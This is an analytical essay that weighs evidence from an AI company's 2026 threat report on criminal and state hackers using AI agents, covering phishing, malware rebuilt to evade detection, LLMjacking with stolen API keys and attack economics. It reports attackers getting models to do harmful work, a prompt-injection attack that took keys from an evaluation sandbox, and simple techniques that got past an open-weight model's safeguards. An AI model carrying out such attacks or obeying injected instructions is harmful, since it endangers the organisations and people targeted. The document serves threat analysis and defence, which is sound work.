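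The affiliates were also good at deceiving people, a skill that may be largely absent from Claude's logs. Anthropic mentions that they phoned employees to trick them into giving access. Büyükkaya, writing for the security company EclecticIQ, describes ShinyHunters affiliates making many such calls through commercial AI phone services, using a voice agent that adapts its story to the victim's answers. So these criminals might have had a good deal of AI help even without Claude.

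Still, members of an established scene are not necessarily experts. They can ask others for advice, borrow tools and buy credentials, and an unskilled affiliate may now be using agents in place of some of that help.

### How the cases fare on the five tests

Anthropic doesn't establish the attackers' earlier skill in either case. It cites no old malware, previous jobs or past break-ins for the hacktivist or any of the affiliates. It uses "low-level" to describe hacktivists as a class, and never says what this one could do before using Claude. Anthropic's account is consistent with the hacktivist being an experienced security tester with strong political views.

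Both cases also leave unclear what the attackers would have achieved without AI, because Anthropic does not compare either campaign with anything the same people had done before. Such a comparison might be possible for the affiliates, since ShinyHunters has a long public history, but someone would first have to link a particular operator to a particular earlier theft.

One GTG-50014 attack meets the test for how much of the work AI did. Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work in that attack, and describes what was taken and how long part of it took. It gives no comparable estimate for the other clusters or the hacktivist. For the hacktivist, it could only have estimated Claude's share, because at least one other model was involved.

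The evidence that the attacks succeeded is better. Anthropic could read much of what the agents retrieved, and it says it contacted victims of the ShinyHunters affiliates. It refers to "confirmed breaches" by frkoo but does not say who confirmed them or name the companies.

Some evidence for the hacktivist's campaign comes from outside Anthropic. Paquette reported that the attacks had reached members of a far-right party, people connected with a training institute, users of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. Those details go beyond Anthropic's account and fit the kinds of organisation it lists. Loupia's article attributes its figures to Anthropic, so it is not a second confirmation. It is fairly well established that the hacktivist stole a large amount of personal data, but Anthropic is unsure of the total and gives a range of 12 to 26 gigabytes.

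Neither case is representative, because Anthropic selected both for being unusual. The count of the hacktivist's targets does at least include failures, and the hacktivist broke into about a third of the targets, but that rate reflects only one hacktivist's results.

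## Do the Russian and Chinese espionage cases show less skill or only less labour?

Anthropic published little about what the hacktivist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates could do before they used Claude. More is known about the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, if Anthropic is right that its activity matches Midnight Blizzard's. Western governments blame Midnight Blizzard for the 2020 SolarWinds operation, which put a backdoor into network management software that up to 18,000 organisations installed.

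Midnight Blizzard also had experience with device code phishing, the kind of phishing that GTG-20006 mainly used. Typing a password on a television or printer is awkward, so some services let people sign in on these devices by entering a short code on another device. In device code phishing, the attacker requests such a code and persuades the victim to enter it on the real sign-in page, which lets the attacker into the victim's account. The attacker doesn't need the password, and a second security check doesn't help if the victim completes it.

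According to Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025), attackers aligned with Russia's interests had been using device code phishing since August 2024. They posed as prominent people on WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams, won the target's trust and then sent an online meeting invitation. Microsoft did not mention any use of AI. In July 2026 Microsoft concluded that these attackers were a part of Midnight Blizzard that specialises in getting into victims' systems.

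The Russian service therefore had people who could do this work before GTG-20006 used Claude for it. For the service as a whole, the case is mainly evidence that Claude saved time and labour.

### What the agents did in the phishing campaign

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The phishing platform alone gave the group access to mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

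During reconnaissance, AI identified the email and remote access systems that possible targets used, and gathered public information to build lists of people to phish. The group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

The group automated most of its phishing. Its AI workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up email servers, sent the phishing emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to change the "skills", which are files of instructions for Claude Code on how to do a particular kind of task. An operator unhappy with the results could revise these instructions instead of doing the next round by hand.

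Anthropic does not say how many emails the group sent, what share of recipients it deceived, or whether agents held the long, friendly conversations that the 2024 attackers used to win trust. Those conversations probably took more judgement than anything else in the earlier campaign.

Once the group had access to an account, it automatically registered its own devices with the victim's organisation, which helped it keep that access. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Inside some networks, Claude also ran commands, collected passwords and moved from one machine to another. A human directed that work and chose each target.

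AI then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A spy service that steals whole mailboxes has to find the few messages worth reading, which used to take people who knew the language and the subject many hours.

Conventional software, rather than AI agents, may account for some of the labour the group saved. In April 2026 Microsoft described a much more widespread device code phishing campaign, which it linked to EvilTokens, a phishing kit sold as a service. AI wrote emails to suit each victim's job, but conventional software could do much of the rest, such as running thousands of short-lived servers and checking whether a victim had signed in. A programmer can write such software once and use it against any number of people. An agent is more useful when the task keeps changing, for example when each ministry needs a different web address and server.

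### When saving labour also replaces skill

The group's theft of drone technology is harder to explain by saved labour alone. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days it reverse-engineered the system, recovering the list of parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Martin reports that the group used Claude for this analysis.

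Reverse-engineering a drone takes different knowledge from phishing a diplomat. A large intelligence service presumably employs people who can do both, but the operator who stole the files may have been able to do only one. Without AI, that operator would have passed the files to a specialist and waited. With Claude, the operator may have been able to do the analysis alone, which would have saved the service time and let the operator do work they previously lacked the skill for.

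Anthropic does not say who did the analysis or how large the group was. It identifies one operator, a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The group also took over WhatsApp accounts, reached live camera feeds and broke into a North African government technology authority, where it stole more than 300,000 national identity records. Either a few people with AI agents or a department of specialists might have done all this, so nobody can calculate how much labour AI saved without knowing the group's size.

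The instruction files suggest another way that saving labour could lower the skill barrier. An expert can write down how to run a phishing campaign, and a recruit can then have an agent follow the instructions. With an ordinary manual, the recruit would have to understand the steps well enough to carry them out. Anthropic gives no example of a recruit at GTG-20006 relying on an agent in this way, and the person who refined the group's files presumably knew enough to see what was going wrong.

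### What Microsoft confirmed about the hotel Wi-Fi attack

Outside investigators have examined one part of the Russian campaign in detail. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that operate Wi-Fi for hotel guests and redirected the guests' traffic to its own servers. It then tried to trick guests into installing malware on their computers and phones. It combined data stolen from those devices with guest information from the hotels' systems to choose whom to pursue further. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

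Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (31 July 2026) supports Anthropic's account of the attack. Microsoft had observed the attack since early May and found compromised Wi-Fi networks in several countries. It attributed the attack to Storm-2945, which it considers another part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers got in, but similarities in the equipment suggested that they might have reached a service that several venues shared. That fits Anthropic's finding that the attackers had compromised the hotels' suppliers.

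Microsoft gives much less detail about AI. It observed the group using AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations and says that the group's AI-assisted phishing began in February 2026, but it does not explain which tasks the AI did. Its most specific evidence is a password-stealing program. The program's consistent style and detailed comments suggested that the author "might have" used AI to write the code, but a careful human programmer could have written the same comments.

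Microsoft also thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on what Anthropic told it.

The first public account of the attack, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), reported compromised equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, but did not mention the attackers using AI. The researchers, who work for the security company ReliaQuest, were looking at network traffic, and a redirected connection looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent set it up. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether the group used AI.

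The attackers redirected all web address lookups, whereas a similar Russian campaign had redirected only the useful ones. Capraro and colleagues thought this might indicate "a less sophisticated or less careful actor". It could mean that a junior member of a capable service was relying on AI, although an experienced operator in a hurry might have made the same choice.

Microsoft found that the attackers' control panel could support individual accounts for several operators. That makes a team more likely but does not prove that several people used it.

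Some of Anthropic's other findings have less outside support. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) points out that Anthropic added details such as the stolen WhatsApp conversations and the access to cameras. Microsoft's account of the hotel attack does not confirm these details.

### Does rebuilding malware shift the cost to defenders?

Security products often detect malware by comparing files with known malicious ones. Once a product detects a program, the attackers have to change it or write a new one, which takes time. GTG-20006 gave this work to AI agents, which monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, modified and rebuilt it until the detection stopped.

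Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". But it adds that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now evade traditional detections faster than defenders can produce them. Anthropic saw agents doing the rebuilding, but it gives no figures for how often they did it, how long a rebuild took or how long the new version went undetected, so it cannot show that the attackers were actually faster.

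ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malware, reported receiving five versions of a small program that fetches further malware within 25 days. Each version had a different digital fingerprint, so a defender who blocked exact copies of one would not have blocked the others. But a comparison of the code showed only two distinct variants.

One programmer could produce a new version every five days without AI, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that it cannot tell from its data whether AI was responsible. The agents may have made many more versions that the company never received. ReversingLabs says it identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report. The company sells malware detection and has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the rebuilding did not hide the malware from every defender.

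Midnight Blizzard could adapt quickly even when there was no sign of AI. Microsoft published its findings on the device code phishing on 13 February 2025, and by the next day it had seen the attackers change their method to one that gave them more lasting access. A group that can respond within a day has less speed to gain from agents than a slower group. Agents still save it labour, because its programmers can do other work while the agents deal with detections.

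Malware that automatically changes its own appearance has also existed since about 1990, and security companies responded by watching what programs do as well as what their files look like. A password stealer still has to read passwords and send them somewhere, however often an agent rebuilds it. Agents can try to disguise that behaviour too, and the comments in the code Microsoft analysed referred to particular Microsoft detections. But disguising behaviour is usually harder than making a file look unfamiliar.

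Other defences don't depend on recognising malware. Microsoft advises organisations to block device code sign-in wherever they can, which would stop this kind of phishing whatever the emails looked like. Such phishing can give an attacker access to mail without putting malware on the victim's computer, so rebuilding would have made no difference to that kind of theft. Capraro and colleagues recommend sending all of a work computer's traffic through the company's own encrypted connection, so that a hotel's Wi-Fi equipment cannot redirect it.

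The shift in effort from attackers to defenders is therefore most plausible where defenders rely on recognising known files. Anthropic makes a similar point when it warns about relying on "static detections alone". Its evidence does not show that attackers have gained the advantage over organisations with other protections.

### The students and the group in Changsha

Anthropic knew more about the backgrounds of the two undergraduates in GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha. Both had some training, and one had interned at a security company, but they were early in their careers, so the case might show AI replacing experience.

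The group ran several projects at once. It tried to break into companies, scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, developed malware, and searched for flaws in security products. A lead agent coordinated some of the work, and the group kept its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions from one session to the next.

The thirteen agents that collected material on a schedule mostly saved labour. Other software summarised and scored what they found, formatted it like an intelligence report and delivered it to a website. Junior analysts have traditionally spent much of their time on this sort of work. Deciding which military publication matters takes judgement, but downloading a public document doesn't take any hacking skill.

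Anthropic says the group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, one of its roughly fifty targets. The group also reached a retailer's internal systems and showed that it could change them. It retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

Anthropic also says that the operators did hands-on work only on victims in China. If so, an automated workflow may have retrieved the Southeast Asian records with little human help. That would be stronger evidence of AI's ability than the collection of public documents, but Anthropic does not explain how the theft happened.

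In the hands-on attacks, some of the access came through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management pages. Claude then mapped the network, found more passwords and used them to reach other machines. An experienced intruder would be familiar with these techniques, but for a student who had never worked inside a large company's network, Claude may have supplied some of the knowledge as well as the labour.

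### Possible, validated and used zero-days

The best evidence that AI replaced scarce expertise comes from the group's search for unknown flaws, which used a system Anthropic calls an "exploit foundry". Agents examined the software inside network equipment, suggested where it might contain a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code on the group's own copies of the product. They repeated the process until something worked. One such workflow produced the dozen or more "possible" zero-days from a single month.

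A suspected zero-day may not be one. Suppose an agent examines the type of remote access device used by Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres, and reports that an unusually long username could crash it. Another part of the program may already reject long usernames, the manufacturer may have fixed the flaw last year, or the agent may have misread the code.

If the researchers make the attack work on a device in their laboratory, they have validated it and shown that the flaw is real in that version of the product. They should still check whether the manufacturer already knows about the flaw, because if it does, the flaw may not be a zero-day. The attack may also fail if Fernhill uses a different version or has changed a setting the attack depends on.

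A zero-day has been used only when somebody exploits it against a real target. Even then, the attempt can fail or set off an alarm before the intruder reaches customer records. Someone who can find a flaw in a laboratory may not know how to exploit it undetected in a working company.

GTG-10007's results are at different stages of this sequence. Anthropic says the group used its own laboratory to validate multiple previously unknown flaws in a major security product. That is more impressive than the dozen possible flaws in network equipment, because the group had tested the attacks. Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen passed such a test.

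The same research programme produced working exploits for several families of network and security equipment, and the group tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations. Anthropic calls these "exploitation attempts" and does not link any successful break-in to one of the new flaws. The published evidence therefore does not show that any successful theft depended on a zero-day.

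### How much skill did AI replace?

The validated flaws alone matter, because companies that make security products employ specialists to find such mistakes before attackers do, and an outsider has usually needed considerable experience to find one they missed. If the two undergraduates found such flaws with Claude, they may have gained an ability that would otherwise have taken years to develop.

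Whether the Chinese case shows less skill is uncertain, because Anthropic does not say which members of the group did the research. The group had operators besides the students, and one of them may have been an expert who taught the students or designed the system. Talented students could also find serious flaws before AI agents existed. Chinese universities have entered strong teams in international hacking competitions for more than a decade.

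The system's designers showed some expertise. They told agents to provide evidence for any flaws they reported, and had copies of the products on which to test exploits. Someone with no training might have accepted the first list of possible flaws and spent weeks trying to exploit ones that did not exist. An agent could recommend these precautions, but the user would still have to recognise when its findings were unconvincing.

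Because the students had training and colleagues, this is a poor test of what a novice can do alone, but a better one of how much experience a trained beginner still needs. To answer that, an investigator would want to compare what each student did with Claude with what they had achieved in competitions, coursework or the internship.

If AI does let such students do the work of senior researchers, the number of people able to attack well-defended organisations could rise sharply, even if attackers still need to have studied computing. Universities produce thousands of graduates with some security training every year, while experts who can find flaws in major security products are rare.

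## How did attackers get AI and tools cheaply, and how does that change the economics?

An attacker who wants to work as GTG-10007 did needs a capable model and scaffolding to run it. Someone who buys access to Claude pays for every request and may lose the account. Several of the attackers Anthropic describes avoided both problems by using other people's API keys, and some also downloaded their scaffolding for free.

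### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic says stolen AI credentials give an attacker "loot", "compute" and "cover". The attacker can sell the credentials, use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and make the activity look like the owner's.

The hacktivist GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month, which provided free computing and hid the requests among the owners' ordinary traffic. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from several of the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks. They used it to break into a French retail chain and probe an online identity platform, so the key's owner paid for attacks on other companies.

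Criminals also steal AI access to sell it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which uses a common name for this theft as its title, describes an underground market in such access. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reported that Google's Mandiant business had found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access. Some victims had never used the AI service involved. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that the thieves used stolen cloud credentials to switch it on.

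One attacker would struggle to use that much computing. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. At that price, $100,000 would pay for more than 1,100 attempts, so bills of this size probably come from reselling access to many customers.

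A stolen key therefore saves a single attacker fairly little money, and a criminal who hopes for a large ransom can afford $85. The cover it provides may be worth more, because an attacker who uses their own account can lose it at any time and may leave payment details behind.

An attacker with an exposed API key doesn't need an account or have to pay for usage, but still needs to know what to ask the model to do. Anthropic therefore overstates the effect when it says that access to an exposed API "removes the barrier to entry" for an attacker.

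### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 was still breaking into hotel-booking and financial platforms when it took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. It sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either from the victim or from buyers on the dark web. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

The actor then targeted the AI industry. One AI vendor had an evaluation sandbox, a closed-off environment for running automated tests, that held the vendor's keys for models from several providers. The actor obtained the keys by inserting malicious instructions into material the sandbox processed. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model can follow instructions contained in text it is only supposed to examine.

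The actor's system automatically switched to the stolen keys. It went on attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets, at the vendor's expense.

A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor repeated one working method with small changes for each company. In one of the actor's workflows, a person defined the target, agents looked for ways in and tried them in parallel, and the system tested whether the access worked before moving on. In a campaign like this, most of the thinking goes into the first target, and each further one takes little extra work. Anthropic does not say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded.

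The actor most wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to it, all of which failed. The keys in this case came from customers' systems, and the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems.

The case is good evidence that agents make an attack cheap to repeat, but it does little to show that they replace skill, because GTG-50020 already had a record of serious break-ins.

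### Genuine and fake resellers

Other groups steal or resell access without necessarily using it to attack anyone. Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that in one investigation Google saw two separate groups working together this way. One resale service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

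The trade was already organised at the start of 2026. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the security company Pillar Security set up decoy AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions against them between December 2025 and January 2026. The company traced the attacks to a supply chain for finding exposed AI systems, checking that they worked and selling access to them.

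Buyers in this market can be cheated too. The group GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The software it gave them also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malicious software stayed on the victim's computer, so when the victim replaced a stolen login, it collected the new one.

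An attacker who finds a working reseller doesn't need to know how to steal a key. But the reseller may substitute another model, and the access ends when the key's owner notices the bill.

### Free attack frameworks

Anyone can now download PentAGI, a framework for running AI agents in attacks, and get much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002 had to build for itself in 2025. Anthropic says that GTG-50020 and the hacktivist both used public frameworks like this, and that several operations in its report ran on such frameworks or modified versions of them.

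A framework such as PentAGI saves a team weeks of programming its own. It also contains some expertise, because its designers have already decided which tools an agent needs and in what order to use them, so it is more likely than a stolen key to lower the skill barrier. However, Anthropic doesn't describe any case in which a novice downloaded PentAGI and used it to break into a company.

Good scaffolding, also called a harness, can make up for a weaker model too. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared Claude Opus with models that anyone can download. The downloadable models were worse at finding flaws in the harder software, but a good harness closed most of the gap.

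Criminals sell simpler products as well. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes MONST3R-AI, a tool that the security company Bitsight found on a criminal forum. The buyer pastes in stolen keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, which takes very little skill. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 systems, which Bitsight could not verify. Even if the findings were genuine, the buyer would still have to break in and make money from the access.

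### Models that no provider can switch off

The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, and Anthropic can ban an account, but neither can stop someone who runs an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. As AISI points out, the developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies on private machines, and users can remove the safeguards.

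Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). This estimate is based on an index that combines cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Some scores rest on only a few tests, so the gap could be somewhat wider or narrower.

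In July AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks but got only as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long attacks.

A lag of six or seven months gives defenders some time to prepare for each new level of ability, but open-weight models can still help attackers. The cases in Anthropic's September report began in December 2025, and some of the attackers probably used Claude models no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. Attackers could now run similar campaigns with GLM-5.3 and leave no record at Anthropic. If many do, Anthropic could find fewer cases even as attacks increase.

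Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with some safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, although the attackers in the September report still got Claude to do a great deal of harmful work. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance when it tested earlier open-weight models.

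In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict offensive AI to well-meaning users.

Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026, though people may discuss a model without attacking anyone with it. Running a large model requires expensive computers and someone who can set them up, but an attacker can avoid both by using a reseller. Pogorelec reports that one reseller offered GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), compared with $1.12 from the official service.

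### When does a company become worth attacking?

Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff "largely unchanged", and that this makes "previously marginal targets viable". A simple formula expresses the idea:

expected profit = p × V − C

Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V is what the attacker earns if it does, and C is what the attacker pays for the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

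The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a criminal is considering attacking a small company that makes plant pots for Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres. The criminal thinks an attack has a 5 percent chance of success and that the company would then pay $20,000 to keep its files private, so an average attempt brings in $1,000. If the attempt takes $2,000 worth of a skilled intruder's time, the criminal can expect to lose $1,000. If agents reduce the cost to $300, the expected result is a gain of $700.

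Now suppose the criminal attacks twenty such companies and, on average, one attack succeeds. The twenty attempts cost $40,000 by hand, so the one victim has to pay at least that much for the criminal to break even. With agents, the attempts cost $6,000, so the victim has to pay only that much. The smallest payoff worth pursuing is C divided by p, which here falls by 85 percent. The maker of plant pots is now worth attacking, even though it is no richer and no easier to break into than before.

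Shao drew the same conclusion in Fortune, arguing that hackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because a successful attack took so much effort, and that agents now make less obvious targets worthwhile. Shao starts from the idea that AI reduces the expertise an attack needs, but the argument works just as well if only experts use AI, because an expert who saves four days on each attack also has a reason to attack smaller companies.

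### What could offset the saving?

Nobody can fill in the formula from Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic does not say what any attacker spent on computing or wages, or what any victim paid. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which gives a rough value for p, but was not trying to make a profit. GTG-50020 may not have received the sum it sought.

Most of the victims in Anthropic's criminal cases, including an airline, an energy company and a large technology provider, were worth attacking before AI agents existed. A rising share of small companies among the victims, or a fall in the typical ransom demand, would be better evidence for the prediction. A few more small victims would not be enough, because criminals have used automated tools against small companies for many years.

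The formula also leaves out the cost of building the system. If the criminal in the example spent $14,000 building and testing it, the first twenty attacks would only recover that money. Public frameworks reduce this cost, so they matter to the economics even if users learn nothing from them. Attackers who plan many attacks also have an advantage, because they can spread the cost over more attacks.

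Even with agents, extortion and resale still require people to negotiate with the victim, collect the money and hide where it came from. If that work costs $6,000 for every successful attack, the average gain in the example falls from $700 to $400, and the smallest payoff worth pursuing doubles to $12,000. The shortage of people may matter even more than their cost. A gang that can negotiate with only four victims a month will choose the four richest, however many small companies its agents have broken into.

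One of Anthropic's fraud cases shows that automation can still leave some work to people. Shao describes an app studio based in China that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, but the studio still hired people to make live video calls. AI may eventually do more of this work, as some criminals already use AI voices to deceive employees by phone.

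The payoff may shrink. If agents make customer records much easier to steal, more criminals will offer them for sale and the price should fall. Victims may also be less willing to pay for silence once several gangs have copied the same files. At a payoff of $5,000, even the $300 attack in the example would lose money.

Defenders can lower the chance of success. If better security reduced it from 5 percent to 1 percent, an average attempt on the plant-pot company would bring in $200 but cost $300. Since the attacks in Anthropic's report relied mostly on familiar weaknesses, ordinary precautions could make a large difference, but small companies are often the least able to take them.

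Companies can also protect their AI keys. David quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, who says this would help protect everyone from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". It would spare the keys' owners some very large bills, but it would do less to stop the attacks, because computing is a small part of what many of them cost and attackers can switch to open-weight models.

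AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 of computing each. Finding more flaws will therefore protect people only if the fixes reach their computers before attackers can study them.

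## Does an attacker's skill still predict the danger or reveal who it is?

Security teams have traditionally used attackers' skill to help decide which ones to worry about most. Skill has also served as a clue to identity, because a very polished attack suggested that a state was responsible. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tells investigators that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It argues that the main difference between criminal groups and state-sponsored ones is now intent.

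Anthropic supports this with cases it chose, which cannot show how often skill misleads investigators. Its data on whether skill predicts danger is broader and comes from the study of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues published in June 2026.

### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru and colleagues compared each account's actions with MITRE ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. Under each tactic it lists techniques for achieving that aim. Sending a false payroll notice to the clerk at Fernhill, the invented chain of garden centres, would be phishing, a technique under the tactic of initial access. Each technique has a number, so two companies can tell whether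 they have seen the same technique.

The researchers summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques in each summary and matched them to the catalogue. This gave them 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, across all 14 tactics. An observation is not necessarily an attack. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches that used an earlier version of the data, an actor might have had Claude carry out a technique or only write code for it. Someone who wrote a password stealer but never used it could therefore look much like someone who stole a company's passwords in this data.

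Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Intent, technical sophistication, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences |

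Risk formulas usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead so that the score still flags, for example, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 60, which is above the average of 56.4 for accounts that used Claude for lateral movement.

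### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the score. They removed sophistication from the score first so that they weren't comparing it partly with itself. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 shows that sophistication accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score.

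Using skill to predict the rest of an account's score would make an analyst's errors only about 4 percent smaller than guessing the average every time. But skill still had some predictive value. If both measures followed a bell curve, an account in the more skilled half would have about a 59 percent chance of also being in the more worrying half.

The number of techniques an actor used was no better a guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group from November 2025, used 30 and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk actors used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the important difference was GTG-1002's scaffolding, which has no ATT&CK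 number and let Claude carry an attack from one stage to the next.

Skill may matter more than the correlation suggests. Claude graded the actors' skill from their prompts and use of tools, so some of the grades are probably wrong, and random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. The selection of accounts may weaken it further. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and investigators may never have noticed unskilled attackers who did nothing alarming. If many of them are missing, skill and danger will seem less closely related among the 832 accounts than among attackers in general.

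Guru and colleagues interpret the correlation as showing that skill only weakly predicts uplift. Uplift differs from danger, because an expert who could rob Fernhill without Claude might gain little from using it and still be the most dangerous intruder the company ever faces.

The researchers also re-ranked all 832 accounts without the points for sophistication. The ranking hardly changed, and the same six accounts stayed at the top in the same order. This is reasonable evidence that those points did not create the group of high scorers. It is weaker evidence about the importance of skill, because sophistication was only one of four factors in the 35-point threat score, so removing it was unlikely to change the order much.

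Drawing on the study, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns companies in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that an attacker they would once have dismissed may be more dangerous than its profile suggests. This is a sensible precaution, but the study does not show how often such attackers are more dangerous than they seem.

### Did the attackers become more dangerous?

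The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The actors' behavior changed less. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent. A small general rise in scores can greatly change a figure like the 56 percent if many accounts were just below the line between low and medium risk.

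Verizon's report suggests that very few of the accounts were in the highest categories. It covered 793 of Anthropic's banned actors, from March 2025 to February 2026, and fewer than 1 percent were at high or critical risk. If Anthropic used the same categories in both publications, nearly all of the rise was a move from low to medium.

Guru and colleagues also report that more people of low and moderate skill were using Claude in live operations. This finding bears most directly on whether AI lowers the skill needed for attacks, but they do not say how many such people there were or whether any succeeded.

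Most misuse was preparation for attacks. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement. The September report describes much more work inside victims' networks, including by the Russian group GTG-20006 and the Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007. Someone who read only those cases would greatly overestimate how often attackers used Claude inside networks.

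Anthropic's bans may explain some of the difference. If the company closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner can't go on to use that account inside a victim's network. The 6.5 percent figure covers what people did before Anthropic stopped them, which may be less than what they intended or later did with another model.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored about ten points higher than the others, and Guru and colleagues found no technique that better marked high risk. But Anthropic designed the score, and its classifiers and investigators awarded some of the points. If they rated activity inside a network as especially harmful, part of the gap comes from those ratings.

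### What Verizon concluded from the data

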